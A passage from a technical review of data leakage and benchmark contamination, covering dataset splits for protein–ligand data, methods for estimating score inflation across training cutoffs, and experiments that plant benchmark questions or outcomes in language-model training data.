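Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2026), in *Addendum*, compared DataSAIL's split of the Leak-Proof PDBBind data with the split by Li and colleagues. DataSAIL's split had slightly lower scaled leakage (0.4277 against 0.4484). This is unsurprising, because DataSAIL minimises scaled leakage, while Li and colleagues controlled a different quantity. The comparison does not show which split has fewer near-copies.

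Neither score is close to zero. The three sets contain about 61%, 26% and 13% of the data. Randomly assigning items to sets of these sizes would give an expected scaled leakage of 1 − 0.61² − 0.26² − 0.13², or about 0.54. Compared with this rough baseline, both splits removed only about a fifth of the leakage.

Joeres and colleagues also scored the official splits of PLINDER, another collection of protein–ligand complexes. The split by date had a scaled leakage of 0.3682, compared with 0.0678 for the strictest similarity split. This fits the finding that new complexes usually have older relatives. However, the score also depends on the sizes of the sets, since a smaller test set has fewer pairs across the split, so the more than fivefold difference may not be due to similarity alone.

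DataSAIL does not always find the best split, because the problem is too hard to solve exactly for large datasets. On PINDER, a collection of protein pairs, its split scored 0.0140, while the official split scored 0.0068 (lower is better).

### The argument over strict screening

Whether to remove new molecules that are closely related to training molecules depends on how people will use the model. If users' own molecules will also have close relatives in the training data, keeping such molecules in the test set does not inflate the score for that use.

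Drug discovery includes both situations. In hit identification, an early stage, chemists search for a molecule with at least some effect on a target. Companies want one they can patent, so, as Steshin explains, chemists often discard candidates that resemble known active molecules before the search begins. A test full of relatives would overstate how useful a model is for this work. In the later stage of lead optimisation, chemists make small changes to a promising molecule and want to know which ones improve it, so a test for this stage needs to include relatives. *Benchmarking compound activity prediction for real-world drug discovery applications* makes the same distinction between varied libraries in early searches and series of similar compounds later. Škrinjar and colleagues also regard accuracy on such series as an important goal, even though they built their benchmark to expose memorisation.

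The main objection to strict screening is that it can make a useful model look poor. Joeres and colleagues warn that DataSAIL's splits give "overly pessimistic" results when the data in real use will resemble the training data. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites early work by Sheridan in which splits that made the test compounds less similar to the training compounds underestimated how well models would do on future compounds. Splits by date gave the closest estimates. A likely reason is that drug companies develop many new compounds from their earlier ones.

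By contrast, *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening* argues that the common splits are too easy. By its standard, a realistic test set differs from the training data as much as modern libraries, some of which contain billions of molecules, differ from typical training compounds. The two positions are compatible because the first concerns a company's next compounds and the second concerns a search through mostly unfamiliar ones.

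An evaluator who keeps related items in the test set should compare the model's score with a baseline. A model can do well on a series of similar molecules by repeating the known value for the most similar one. Steshin therefore requires models for lead optimisation to do better than a baseline that assumes a small change to a molecule leaves its properties unchanged.

Lavertu and colleagues recommend basing the similarity threshold on a sample of the items people will use the model on. The evaluator measures how similar each sampled item is to its nearest training item, then chooses a threshold that gives the test set roughly the same distribution of similarities. A method described in *Machine learning for RNA-targeting drug design* (2025) lets the evaluator specify what share of the test set should fall in each range of similarity. Both methods suit a company that knows what it will work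 on next, but they are harder to apply to a general model such as AlphaFold 3, whose users have many different purposes.

Strict screening also discards data. To get a test set of about 10% with no similarity above 0.4, Steshin's simplest method discarded 17% of the molecules in one dataset and 14% in another. A better algorithm reduced these losses to 1.5% and 3.8% by choosing more carefully which molecules to train on, but someone testing a finished model can't make that choice. A limit of 50 on pocket and pose similarity would remove three quarters of the ligands that Škrinjar and colleagues collected.

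### Reporting scores by similarity band

An evaluator can keep all the new items and report results by similarity instead of choosing one threshold. The evaluator groups the items into bands by their similarity to their closest relative in the training data, such as 0–20% or 20–40%, and scores each band separately. Readers looking for new kinds of molecule can then consult the low bands, while those working on a familiar series can consult the high ones.

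Separate scores also let readers estimate a model's accuracy on their own mix of items. Suppose a model is right on 80% of items above 50 and on 30% of those below. If 75% of the test items are above 50, its overall accuracy is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 30 = 67.5%. If 20% of a project's items are above 50, the same two scores give an estimated accuracy of 40%. This estimate assumes that the project's items are about as hard as the test items in the same band.

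Lavertu and colleagues compared their neural network's performance on test peptides with close and distant relatives in the training set, using one random split. The correlation between predicted and measured potency was 0.729 for the 1,494 test peptides with a training relative of at least 80% identity, and 0.498 for the 231 whose nearest training relative was at or below 50%. Because the first group was much larger, a single overall score would mostly have reflected the easier cases.

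The main drawback of bands is that they reduce the sample size, especially where the items are most novel. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) evaluated several models on the lowest band of the benchmark by Škrinjar and colleagues, with scores below 20. Only 90 ligands had predictions from all the models. AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 26 of them, or 29%. The 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the same success rate on 2,000 ligands. A difference of a few points between two models in this band could easily be due to chance.

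Wider bands contain more items but mix easier and harder ones. Škrinjar and colleagues used three bands for one comparison, with 154 complexes scoring 0–40, 478 scoring 40–70 and 256 scoring 70–100. Whatever the width, evaluators still have to choose a similarity measure, since the invented complex above would fall in a low band by sequence identity and a high one by pocket and pose.

The shortage is worse for newer models. Of the 2,600 complexes released after September 2021, only 1,028 came out after 1 June 2023, the training cutoff of Boltz-2, a later model. The low-similarity bands also shrink because a model with a later cutoff has trained on more structures, so some complexes that were once unlike anything in the training data now have a close relative there.

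## Theory: what a score gap across the cutoff can identify

Once an evaluator has dated and screened the newer items, the before-and-after gap is simple to calculate by subtraction, but working out how much of it comes from leakage is harder. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone, however many, cannot determine this, and then work out what further information would determine it.

### Skill, recency and leakage

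Zhang and Stadie consider forecasting questions with yes/no answers and score them by a loss, on which lower is better. Their main example is the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 1. For questions of a given difficulty and date,

observed loss = honest loss − leakage

The honest loss is the loss the model would have had using only information it could legitimately have. Leakage is how much knowing the outcome lowered the loss. Score inflation is the average leakage over the questions from before the cutoff.

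The honest loss reflects both the skill the evaluator wants to measure and a recency effect. Training data usually cover recent years more densely than earlier ones, and a model's knowledge goes out of date after the cutoff. A model with a June cutoff may forecast a July election well because it knows the candidates and the polls, but do worse on an election the following spring. Neither result has leaked, but the difference in performance resembles one caused by leakage of the July result.

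Zhang and Stadie account for differences in difficulty by comparing questions to which a crowd of forecasters gave similar probabilities at the time. This removes distribution shift only to the extent that the crowd's uncertainty reflects what makes a question hard for the model.

The assumptions are that leakage before the cutoff can lower the loss but not raise it, and that there is no leakage after the cutoff. The recency effect can take any form.

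Leakage is zero after the cutoff only if evaluators date the questions correctly. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examines language models' forecasts of whether phase 3 cancer trials would run to completion. Every trial in the test had reached its primary completion, when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome, before the training cutoff of one of the models, Claude. Claude's training data could therefore include news of how any of these trials ended. Sorting the trials by the date their results were posted gives a recent group that looks safe, but comparing it with earlier groups would mean subtracting one possibly inflated score from another.

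### Why scores alone leave the inflation open

Take a model with a mean loss of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.25 on questions from after it. The honest loss after the cutoff is 0.25, because leakage there is zero. Before the cutoff there are two unknowns and only one equation:

0.15 = honest loss − leakage

All of these explanations produce exactly the same scores:

| Explanation | Honest loss before the cutoff | Leakage before the cutoff |
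|---|---|---|
| Only a recency effect | 0.15 | 0 |
| A recency effect and some leakage | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Only leakage | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Leakage, on older questions that were honestly harder for the model | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| The most leakage possible | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The honest loss can't exceed 1, so any inflation from 0 to 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 fits the data. In general, the upper limit is 1 minus the mean loss before the cutoff. Scoring ten times as many questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely but wouldn't narrow the range.

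The top of this range is unrealistic, since a model with an honest loss of 1 would be certain and wrong on every question. An evaluator might reasonably assume that the model's honest forecasts were no worse than answering 50% every time, which gives a loss of 0.25. That would narrow the range to between 0 and 0.10, although an overconfident model can do worse than 0.25. Even then, leakage could account for all of the 0.10 gap or none of it. The problem also arises in practice. Zhang and Stadie found significant gaps in four of five leading models on questions that all postdated the models' cutoffs.

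The absence of a gap is also inconclusive. If the loss were 0.15 on both sides of the cutoff, the model might have no leakage, or leakage might have lowered its loss on the older questions from 0.25 to 0.15.

A gap can also disappear when evaluators use a language model to turn the source text into questions. Earlier researchers did this with a set of mathematics papers and found no drop in accuracy after the cutoff. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, instead blanked out words in the same papers' abstracts and asked the same models to fill them in. Accuracy was 3.5 to 5.3 percentage points lower after the cutoff. The flat result on the generated questions therefore can't show that the papers were missing from the training data. The models may still have gained nothing on those questions from having seen the papers, because the new wording no longer triggered recall.

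Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) had already proved a related result for economic forecasts in *The Memorization Problem*. They argue that once a model has trained on the outcomes, any forecast it makes is consistent with both skill and memory, even if the evaluator tells it to ignore everything after a certain date. An accurate forecast could come from memory, and an inaccurate one could come from a model that remembers the outcome but imitates a less informed forecaster. They conclude that evaluators can measure forecasting ability reliably only on data from after the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie also prefer newer outcomes when evaluators can wait for them, but argue that the older scores are still usable if the evaluator has a suitable reference for the honest loss.

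### How partial recall changes a score

A model need not remember an outcome fully for its score to improve. Zhang and Stadie describe recall as moving the honest forecast a share *w* of the way towards what actually happened, so that *w* is 0 for no recall and 1 for complete recall. If the honest loss on a question is *b*₀, the remaining error is 1 − *w* times its original size. Squaring it gives a remaining loss of (1 − *w*)² × *b*₀, so

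inflation = *b*₀ − (1 − *w*)² × *b*₀ = *b*₀ × *w*(2 − *w*)

For example, an honest forecast of 0.4 for an event that happens has a loss of 0.6² = 0.36. Recall changes it as follows:

| *w* | Forecast | Loss | Inflation | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 75% |
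| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.36 | 100% |

Because the Brier score squares the error, a model that moves its forecast halfway to the true outcome gets three quarters of the improvement it would get from knowing that outcome. A few passing remarks in the training data can therefore improve a model's score a lot, even if they only make the outcome seem more likely.

The formula also implies that most of the inflation comes from questions the model would otherwise have got badly wrong. For an event that happens, complete recall lowers the loss by only 0.01 if the honest forecast was 0.9, but by 0.81 if it was 0.1. The share of leaked questions is therefore a poor guide to the inflation. In a test of 100 questions, complete recall of 50 questions of the first kind would lower the mean loss by 0.005, while recall of ten of the second kind would lower it by 0.081.

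This simplified account of recall leaves out leaked text that misleads, such as a news report that later proved false. It lets *w* differ between questions, but anyone who applies a single *w* to a whole test assumes that the model recalls easy and surprising outcomes equally well. When Zhang and Stadie planted outcomes in a model's training data, recall was weaker on the hardest questions, so a single *w* overstated the inflation on those questions.

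Inflation follows a different rule on tasks that a model either passes or fails, such as programming problems. If the model would solve a problem without memorisation with probability *p*₀, and reproduces a memorised solution with probability *w*, the inflation is *w*(1 − *p*₀). Halving *w* therefore halves the inflation. The introduction's formula for copied test questions implies the same inflation.

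Partial recall can also make a model's forecasts look underconfident. Suppose a model without leakage would forecast 50% on every question in a set. A model that partly recalls the outcomes might instead forecast 75% for events that happened and 25% for events that didn't. Every event it rates at 75% happens and none of those it rates at 25% do, so its forecasts are too close to 50%. Zhang and Stadie test for this pattern by asking each question in several wordings, averaging the forecasts, and checking whether high averages tend to be too low and low averages too high. The test can detect leakage but not measure how much there is. It also misses complete recall, which leaves no error to examine, and the overconfidence common in language models hides the pattern unless the evaluator first corrects for it using questions known to be free of leakage.

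### A jump at the cutoff

A sudden rise in the loss at the cutoff date is evidence of leakage. Leakage stops at that date, whereas performance without leakage should drift gradually with time.

Economists call this method regression discontinuity. They might use it to study a scholarship for every student above a certain exam mark. Students just above and just below the mark are much alike, so a jump in their later earnings at that mark probably comes from the scholarship. The method needs a continuity assumption. *Effect Identification and Unit Categorization in the Multi-Score Regression Discontinuity Design* (2025) explains that this assumption makes cases just above and just below the threshold comparable in all relevant respects.

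For a forecasting model, the evaluator plots the loss on each question against its date, fits one curve to the questions before the cutoff and another to those after it, and extends both to the cutoff. If the earlier curve reaches 0.18 there and the later one 0.23, then under the continuity assumption, leakage lowers the loss by 0.05 on questions resolved just before the cutoff. A recency effect alone would make the curves slope but would not produce a jump at the cutoff.

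The assumption can fail if the benchmark's maintainers changed their source of questions in the same month as the cutoff. Evaluators therefore repeat the calculation at other dates, where scores should not jump. If similar jumps appear there, something other than the cutoff is probably causing them.

A jump measures leakage only near the cutoff. To estimate the average leakage over all the older questions, an evaluator has to extend the later curve back across the earlier period and treat it as the loss without leakage. The estimate can depend heavily on the choice of curve. On one programming benchmark, Zhang and Stadie found that the implied correction to a version of GPT-4o's score ranged from −17.5 to +10.2 percentage points.

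Leakage can also be hard to see at the cutoff even when it is common on older questions. Text about events in the final weeks before the cutoff has had little time to reach the training data. The stated cutoff may also be later than the date when the relevant training data ends. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the main training corpus of OLMo-2, an open language model, for statements and minutes from the US central bank's interest-rate committee. The last document they found was from 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. If the model's knowledge of economic outcomes also ended around then, a test at the stated cutoff would find no jump in score, however much the model had memorised from earlier years. A leaked result also helps very little when the event was almost settled in advance, such as an election whose result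 was already obvious from polls before the cutoff.

In other cases the jump overstates how much contamination inflated the older score. Training on leaked outcomes can change how a model answers questions whose outcomes it has never seen, which Zhang and Stadie call spillover. For instance, a model trained on reports of many events that didn't happen may become biased towards "no". Suppose memory lowers the loss before the cutoff by 0.03, and the bias doesn't raise the loss there because most of the answers are "no". If the bias raises the loss after the cutoff by 0.02, the jump is 0.05. Contamination caused the whole jump, but it inflated the older score by only 0.03.

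### Comparison with a clean model

Another way is to score a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes on either side of the tested model's cutoff. Any change in this clean model's loss across the cutoff must come from the recency effect or from the questions. Subtracting that change from the change in the tested model's loss leaves the inflation, provided that both models' losses would have changed by the same amount without leakage. Economists call this difference-in-differences.

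| | Loss before the tested model's cutoff | Loss after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Clean model | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Difference | | | 0.04 |

Here, 0.06 of the 0.10 gap would have appeared without leakage, so the inflation is 0.04. Adding this to the tested model's loss on the older questions gives a leakage-adjusted loss of 0.19. Unlike a jump at the cutoff, the 0.04 is an average over all the older questions. The clean model forecasts less well than the tested one throughout, but this doesn't affect the estimate because the calculation uses only the change in each model's loss. Both models do need to answer the same mix of questions.

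It is hard to find a clean model with the same recency effect as the tested model. If the clean model is too weak to use recent knowledge, its loss may rise by only 0.02, and the evaluator would estimate the inflation at 0.08, twice the true figure. If the clean model's loss rises by 0.10, more than the tested model's would without leakage, the estimate would be zero and the evaluator would miss the leakage.

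The two requirements also conflict. To be clean on the older questions, a model normally needs a cutoff earlier than all of them, so every question lies further from its cutoff than from the tested model's. This doesn't bias the comparison if knowledge goes out of date at a steady rate, because both models then lose the same amount from one period to the next. If most of the decline comes soon after the cutoff, the older model may already be past that decline, and the comparison will then overstate leakage.

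Evaluators can check part of this on questions that postdate both models' cutoffs, where neither model can benefit from leakage and their losses should move in parallel. Zhang and Stadie measure how much the tested model's advantage changes per month on such questions. If it shrinks by 0.005 a month, and the older and newer questions in the main comparison are on average six months apart, a difference of 0.03 would arise without any leakage, which is most of the 0.04 in the example. The check assumes that the trend was the same in the earlier period, which nobody can observe directly because leakage may have inflated the tested model's scores there.

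An older version of the same commercial model is often a natural comparison. Some benchmarks also keep forecasts that models submitted before the outcomes existed, which cannot contain leaked answers. Arunkumar and colleagues used ChronoGPT, a family of language models each trained only on text up to the end of a particular year, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. ChronoGPT has about 1.55 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while the ordinary models in the study had up to 14 billion. A difference between them could therefore come from the larger models' greater ability as well as from their training data.

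### How many items a test needs

Even with a perfect reference, a small test can miss substantial leakage. If a test has *n* yes/no items on each side of the cutoff, and accuracy is *p* on both sides, the standard error of the gap (its typical size from chance alone) is

√(2 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With 200 items on each side and 50% accuracy, the standard error of the gap is √(0.5 ÷ 200) = 0.05. A gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.14. Zhang and Stadie use the same rule to state the smallest effect each of their comparisons could reliably detect.

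| Items on each side | Standard error of the gap | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 800 | 0.025 | 0.07 |
| 3,200 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |

With 200 items on each side, the test would miss a true effect of 0.10 about half the time and one of 0.05 more than 80% of the time. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many items. At 90% accuracy instead of 50%, the same 200 items on each side could detect an effect of about 0.08.

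Adding a clean model increases the noise. If it answered a separate set of questions of the same size, the smallest detectable effect would rise from 0.14 to about 0.20. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the noise, because an unusually hard question tends to lower both scores. A search for a jump is noisier because it relies mostly on the items near the cutoff, which are only part of the test.

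These calculations assume that items are independent, but many are not. Ten questions about one election provide much less information than questions about ten elections. Arunkumar and colleagues had this problem when they measured whether leakage improved estimates of US economic growth, because their 150 estimates covered only 50 quarters. The smallest improvement they could reliably detect was between 8.8% and 13.1% of the forecast error, so they could easily have missed leakage that lowered the error by 5%. The effects they estimated for models that might have seen the outcomes ranged from −0.9% to +3.4%, and none was statistically significant. These effects also depended heavily on which pandemic quarters were included. The researchers had already dropped the two most extreme quarters of 2020. Leaving out the rest of that year made nearly all the effects positive, while leaving out 2021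 instead made them all negative.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues make the same objection to testing a model mostly on older data and adding a small sample from after the cutoff as a check. With a small sample, a model with real skill and one that relied on memory can produce statistically indistinguishable results. For example, an estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.12. This is evidence against very large leakage but is compatible with an inflation of 10 points.

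### When the training data is open

For a commercial language model, evaluators usually have to use an item's date as a proxy for whether the model could have seen it. When the training data is public, as it is for many models in biology, they can measure an item's similarity to that data directly. They can then compare scores on items from the same month with and without close relatives in the training data, and a difference between the two groups cannot come from their dates.

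The before-and-after gap can be misleading for such models because new items often have old relatives. Suppose the look-up model from the introduction also copies answers from close relatives, always correctly. If 60% of the older items and 40% of the newer ones have close relatives in the training set, its accuracy is 80% on the older items and 70% on the newer, a gap of only 10 points. Scoring the items separately by similarity would show 100% accuracy on those with close relatives and 50% on those without. For someone studying unfamiliar proteins, even the score on the newer items is 20 points too high.

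Using similarity does not remove every confounder. Proteins with many relatives in a database tend to be the ones biologists have studied most, and they may be easier for other reasons. A model can also learn a real pattern from a protein family and apply it correctly to a new member, which would raise its score on related items without memorisation.

Open training data is useful for language models too, though a search is less complete. For each central bank document, Arunkumar and colleagues searched OLMo-2's corpus for 14-word passages that had not appeared in any earlier document. They found passages from 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and from none released from 2023 onwards. This let them check a common substitute for searching, which uses the probabilities a model gives to a text to guess whether it was in the training data. Among documents of the same type and year, the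 guesses were little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54. Across the whole collection, the guesses mostly separated the committee's short statements from its minutes.

A model may have been trained on a paraphrase of a passage even if the passage itself is missing from the corpus. For a model trained on a fixed list of protein structures, a search can come much closer to covering all the training data. If the training set is open, an evaluator can also delete the related items, retrain the model and measure its honest loss directly.

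## Experiments in which the evaluator controls the training data

Researchers who train a model themselves can measure how well it would have done without leakage, which they cannot tell from a finished model's scores alone. The most direct method is to train two models on the same text but add the test answers to only one model's training data. If a dataset already leaks, researchers can split it into training and test sets in several ways and compare the results, or delete the related items and train again. These comparisons need more care because a new split usually changes the test items or the amount of training data as well as the leakage.

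### Benchmark questions planted in the training text

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models from scratch. Both models in a pair learned from the same English web text, but one model's text also contained inserted passages, including questions and answers from standard benchmarks. The researchers randomly assigned each question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Random assignment makes it easier to tell whether a model remembered a question because of the copies or because the question was simple. They also deleted 7,540 web documents that already matched the inserted material, so that the copy counts would be accurate. The insertions made up only 0.016% of the larger training corpus, which had 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

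Zhang and Stadie used the published accuracies to calculate how much the copies helped. These are averages over four benchmarks, for the pair with 8 billion parameters and the larger corpus:

| Copies of a question in training | Increase in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 20.7 |
| 64 | 38.0 |
| 256 | 40.3 |

The contaminated model was 2.2 points less accurate than its clean partner on questions with no copies, so Zhang and Stadie measured each increase from that starting point. The effect of a single copy was too small to distinguish from chance in this pair. But Wei, Godbole and colleagues found that one copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks in models trained on only 100 billion tokens.

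The same number of copies had less effect in a larger corpus and more effect on a larger model, so the number of copies alone does not determine the inflation. Commercial models are often larger than Hubble's and train on far more text (Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens). These two differences have opposite effects on the inflation, so the figures in the table can't be applied directly to commercial models.

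Memorization also depended on when a passage appeared in training. In a set of smaller models, passages inserted only during the first quarter of training left no measurable memory in the final model. The same passages inserted during the last quarter left more than passages spread over the whole run. Hubble's developers shuffled their corpus, so a document's place in training did not depend on when it was written, and an old document could come last. A before-and-after comparison sorts questions by date, so it does not account for training order.

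Training on the planted questions barely improved accuracy on other questions from the same benchmarks, and on WinoGrande that accuracy fell. Memory also depended on the wording. A model trained on paraphrased questions from the MMLU benchmark failed to answer the originals, which fits the earlier finding that rewriting source text as questions can hide a before-and-after gap. But models trained on paraphrased biographies could recall details about the people when asked in a new way. News about a forecasting question probably resembles the biographies more than the quiz questions, since many articles report one outcome in different words.

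### Why dropping contaminated questions may not be enough

An evaluator who knows which questions leaked can drop them and average over the rest. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tested this correction on the Hubble models. They drew many test sets of 500 questions, with 30% of the questions in each set contaminated, and used the clean model's accuracy on the same questions as the correct score. Dropping the contaminated questions worked when contamination was random, but not when it fell mainly on hard questions.

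Suppose the 150 contaminated questions are the hard ones. Without leakage, the model would get 245 of the other 350 right (70%) and 45 of the 150 (30%), for an accuracy of 58%. If it has memorised all 150, it scores 79%. Dropping those questions gives 70%, which is still 12 points too high because only the easier questions remain. To recover the 58%, the evaluator also has to estimate how the model would have answered the hard questions without leakage, for example from how difficult they are for another language model.

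Detectors based on the probabilities that a model gives to a text reliably identified contaminated questions only when there were many copies of them. Their AUC was between 0.52 and 0.56, hardly better than chance, for questions with one copy, and at least 0.98 for those with 64 or 256 copies. A single copy does little harm, but sixteen copies are more troubling because they raised accuracy by about 21 points while the detectors' AUC was only 0.66 to 0.79.

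Wei, Li and colleagues propose that developers plant a few test questions in the training data at known rates, to check how a detector responds to questions the model has trained on. They call this spiking. Ten planted questions were enough to turn a simple detector's output into a reasonable probability that a question had leaked, but estimating how the model would have answered without the leak took far more data. Only the developer can use spiking, so it doesn't help outsiders who test a finished commercial model.

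### Twin models with planted outcomes

Hubble's questions have no dates, so the suite can't show what leakage looks like across a training cutoff. To show this, Zhang and Stadie trained a pair of models by continuing the training of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on two versions of the same text. Most of it was Wikipedia text, about 95 million tokens. They mixed in documents about real forecasting questions that had resolved before April 2026, the artificial cutoff. A language model had written these documents in the style of news articles, encyclopedia entries and analysts' notes.

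One twin, here called the informed twin, trained on documents that stated what had happened. The control twin trained on the same documents with the outcomes removed. A second language model checked that a reader could answer the question from the first version but not the second. The experiment covered 988 questions, after Zhang and Stadie excluded 115 that the starting model already answered correctly and with confidence. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its documents.

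Comparison with the control twin separates leakage from legitimate knowledge. The control twin's documents still described the candidates, companies or disputes involved, and on these topics its Brier score was 0.036 better than the starting model's. Both twins learned this background, so a difference between their scores should come from the stated outcomes.

On questions with no documents, the twins did about equally well. The informed twin's advantage was −0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.025 to 0.017), so training on many outcomes did not measurably improve its forecasts of other questions from the same period. Its advantage grew with the number of documents, from about 0.01 with one document to about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64.

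The advantage also varied between questions. Zhang and Stadie sorted them by how wrong the control twin's forecast had been. With 64 documents, the inflation was 0.010 in the fifth with the smallest errors and 0.128 in the fifth with the largest. This agrees broadly with their theory of partial recall, in which a model gains most where it would otherwise have been badly wrong. But the sorting may exaggerate the pattern, because questions on which the control twin did badly by chance also tend to show a large difference between the twins. The pattern disappeared when they sorted by how uncertain human forecasters had been beforehand. The inflation was then 0.068 in each of the two more certain thirds and 0.053 in the least certain, so an auditor could not have used the crowd's uncertainty to predict which questions would be most inflated.

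Zhang and Stadie then analysed the twins as an outsider would, by comparing scores across the artificial cutoff. They added 543 questions that resolved after that cutoff and scored each forecast by how much it improved on the crowd's Brier score, so higher scores were better.

| | Informed twin | Control twin |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after gap | +0.053 | +0.001 |
| Jump within 90 days of the cutoff | +0.052 | +0.012 |

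The informed twin's jump was statistically significant, and a check 120 days earlier found no jump. The test thus detected the leakage and dated it correctly, but it overestimated the amount. The jump was more than twice the true inflation, which averaged 0.024 over all 988 questions.

Most of the excess has to do with the answers Zhang and Stadie planted. Of these, 83% were "no", and the informed twin became more inclined to forecast "no" in general, which is the spillover described earlier. Its average probability of "yes" was about 0.1 lower than the control twin's, even on post-cutoff questions that appeared in neither twin's documents. This bias did little harm to its forecasts on the older questions, where about 17% of the events happened, but more on the newer ones, where 35.5% did.

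Suppose, for example, that the bias lowers a forecast from 30% to 20%. If the event happens, the Brier score worsens by 0.15, from 0.49 to 0.64. If it doesn't, the score improves by 0.05, from 0.09 to 0.04. The average score improves by about 0.016 when 17% of events happen, but worsens by about 0.021 when 35.5% do. The same bias therefore makes the older scores look better and the newer ones worse. In the experiment, the bias worsened the score by 0.003 before the cutoff and by 0.028 after it.

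Zhang and Stadie divide the informed twin's jump of 0.052 near the cutoff into 0.025 from memorised outcomes, 0.015 from the change in how much this bias harms performance, and 0.012 that also appeared in the control twin. None of the three is statistically significant alone, so the proportions are uncertain. Zhang and Stadie also expect the bias to be weaker in ordinary contamination, where reports of outcomes are sparser in the training text. The experiment used a single base model and a short period of extra training.

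The informed twin's gap of 0.053 would be hard to interpret without the other twin for comparison. Zhang and Stadie found gaps of 0.044 to 0.061 in four leading models that had no leakage, so an auditor who saw only these five gaps could not have picked out the contaminated model.

### One dataset divided in several ways

Researchers who work with scientific databases more often compare different splits of existing data. In *Beyond the hype*, Lenselink, ten Dijke and colleagues (2017) did this with ChEMBL, a public database of how strongly chemical compounds act on proteins. They trained several methods to predict whether a compound was active against a given protein, using data on 204,085 compounds and 1,227 proteins.

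One of their measures was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the predicted and true yes/no labels. It is 1 for perfect predictions, about 0 for guessing and −1 if every prediction is wrong. It is calculated from the numbers of true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

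If a model is right about 75 of 100 active compounds and 75 of 100 inactive ones, the MCC is (5,625 − 625) ÷ 10,000 = 0.5.

The methods had an average Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.49 on a random split. When Lenselink and colleagues trained them on data published before 2013 and tested them on later data, the average was 0.18. If half the compounds were active and the methods made errors equally often on active and inactive compounds, these averages would correspond to accuracies of about 75% and 59%.

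A likely reason is that one chemistry paper often reports a series of similar compounds, which a random split divides between the training and test sets. A split by publication year puts all of a paper's compounds in the same set.

Leakage may not explain the entire drop. Later papers may study different kinds of compounds from earlier ones, and some methods could not make predictions for every compound-protein pair. Lenselink and colleagues filled these gaps with random numbers, which pulls the MCC towards 0. If gaps were more common in the temporal test, perhaps because some proteins had little or no earlier data, they would have lowered its score even without leakage.

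The choice of split also changed which method looked best. Of nine methods, a random forest that used information about both the compound and the protein had the highest MCC on the random split but the seventh highest on the temporal one. A neural network using the same kinds of information went from fourth to first. A researcher who chose a method by its random-split score would therefore have picked one of the weaker ones for new compounds. Random forests also gained the most from copied records in Sharma's experiment.

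An older enzyme study, *EnzML* (De Ferrari, Aitken and colleagues, 2012), shows how much of such a drop can have causes other than leakage. *EnzML* predicted EC numbers with a method close to the look-up model in the introduction. The method describes each protein by its InterPro signatures, which are catalogued patterns in protein sequences, then finds the training protein with the most similar signatures and copies its EC numbers. A prediction counted as correct only if it contained all of the protein's EC numbers and no others.

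| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nine tenths of 300,747 older proteins | The remaining tenth | 98% |
| All the older proteins | 16,938 proteins added to Swiss-Prot from January 2011 to March 2012 | 79% |
| Nine tenths of the newer proteins | The remaining tenth | 92% |

The last two rows have the same test proteins, because cross-validation uses each tenth of the data once as the test set. The fall from 92% to 79% therefore can't come from harder test proteins. The main difference is that 13% of the newer entries had EC numbers missing from the older data, so EnzML could not predict them. It got about 91% of the other entries right (79 ÷ 87). That is close to 92%, so the new EC numbers can explain nearly all of the fall.

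The paper doesn't explain why accuracy on known functions was about 91% for the newer proteins and 98% for the older ones. The older test proteins may have had closer relatives in the training data, or the newer proteins may have been harder. Either way, 79% is a fair estimate of the accuracy a biologist could have expected from EnzML on that year's new entries, since some of them did have new functions.

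De Ferrari and colleagues also tried to remove related proteins. They grouped the older proteins into clusters at 50% sequence identity and kept one from each. This discarded 80% of the proteins, but accuracy hardly changed. Only 3% of the signatures disappeared, so a test protein could often still be matched to a training protein with the same signatures. Screening by sequence identity does little to stop a look-up that compares other features, such as signatures.

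A separate test of EnzML covered 503 proteins that were already in UniProt's unreviewed section and whose labels changed when curators moved them into Swiss-Prot. Nearly all were enzymes. EnzML predicted 69% of their new labels correctly, compared with 79% accuracy on the newly added entries as a whole. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but they are consistent with ECPred's results, in which new labels on old records were also unusually hard to predict.

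### When one compound has several test results

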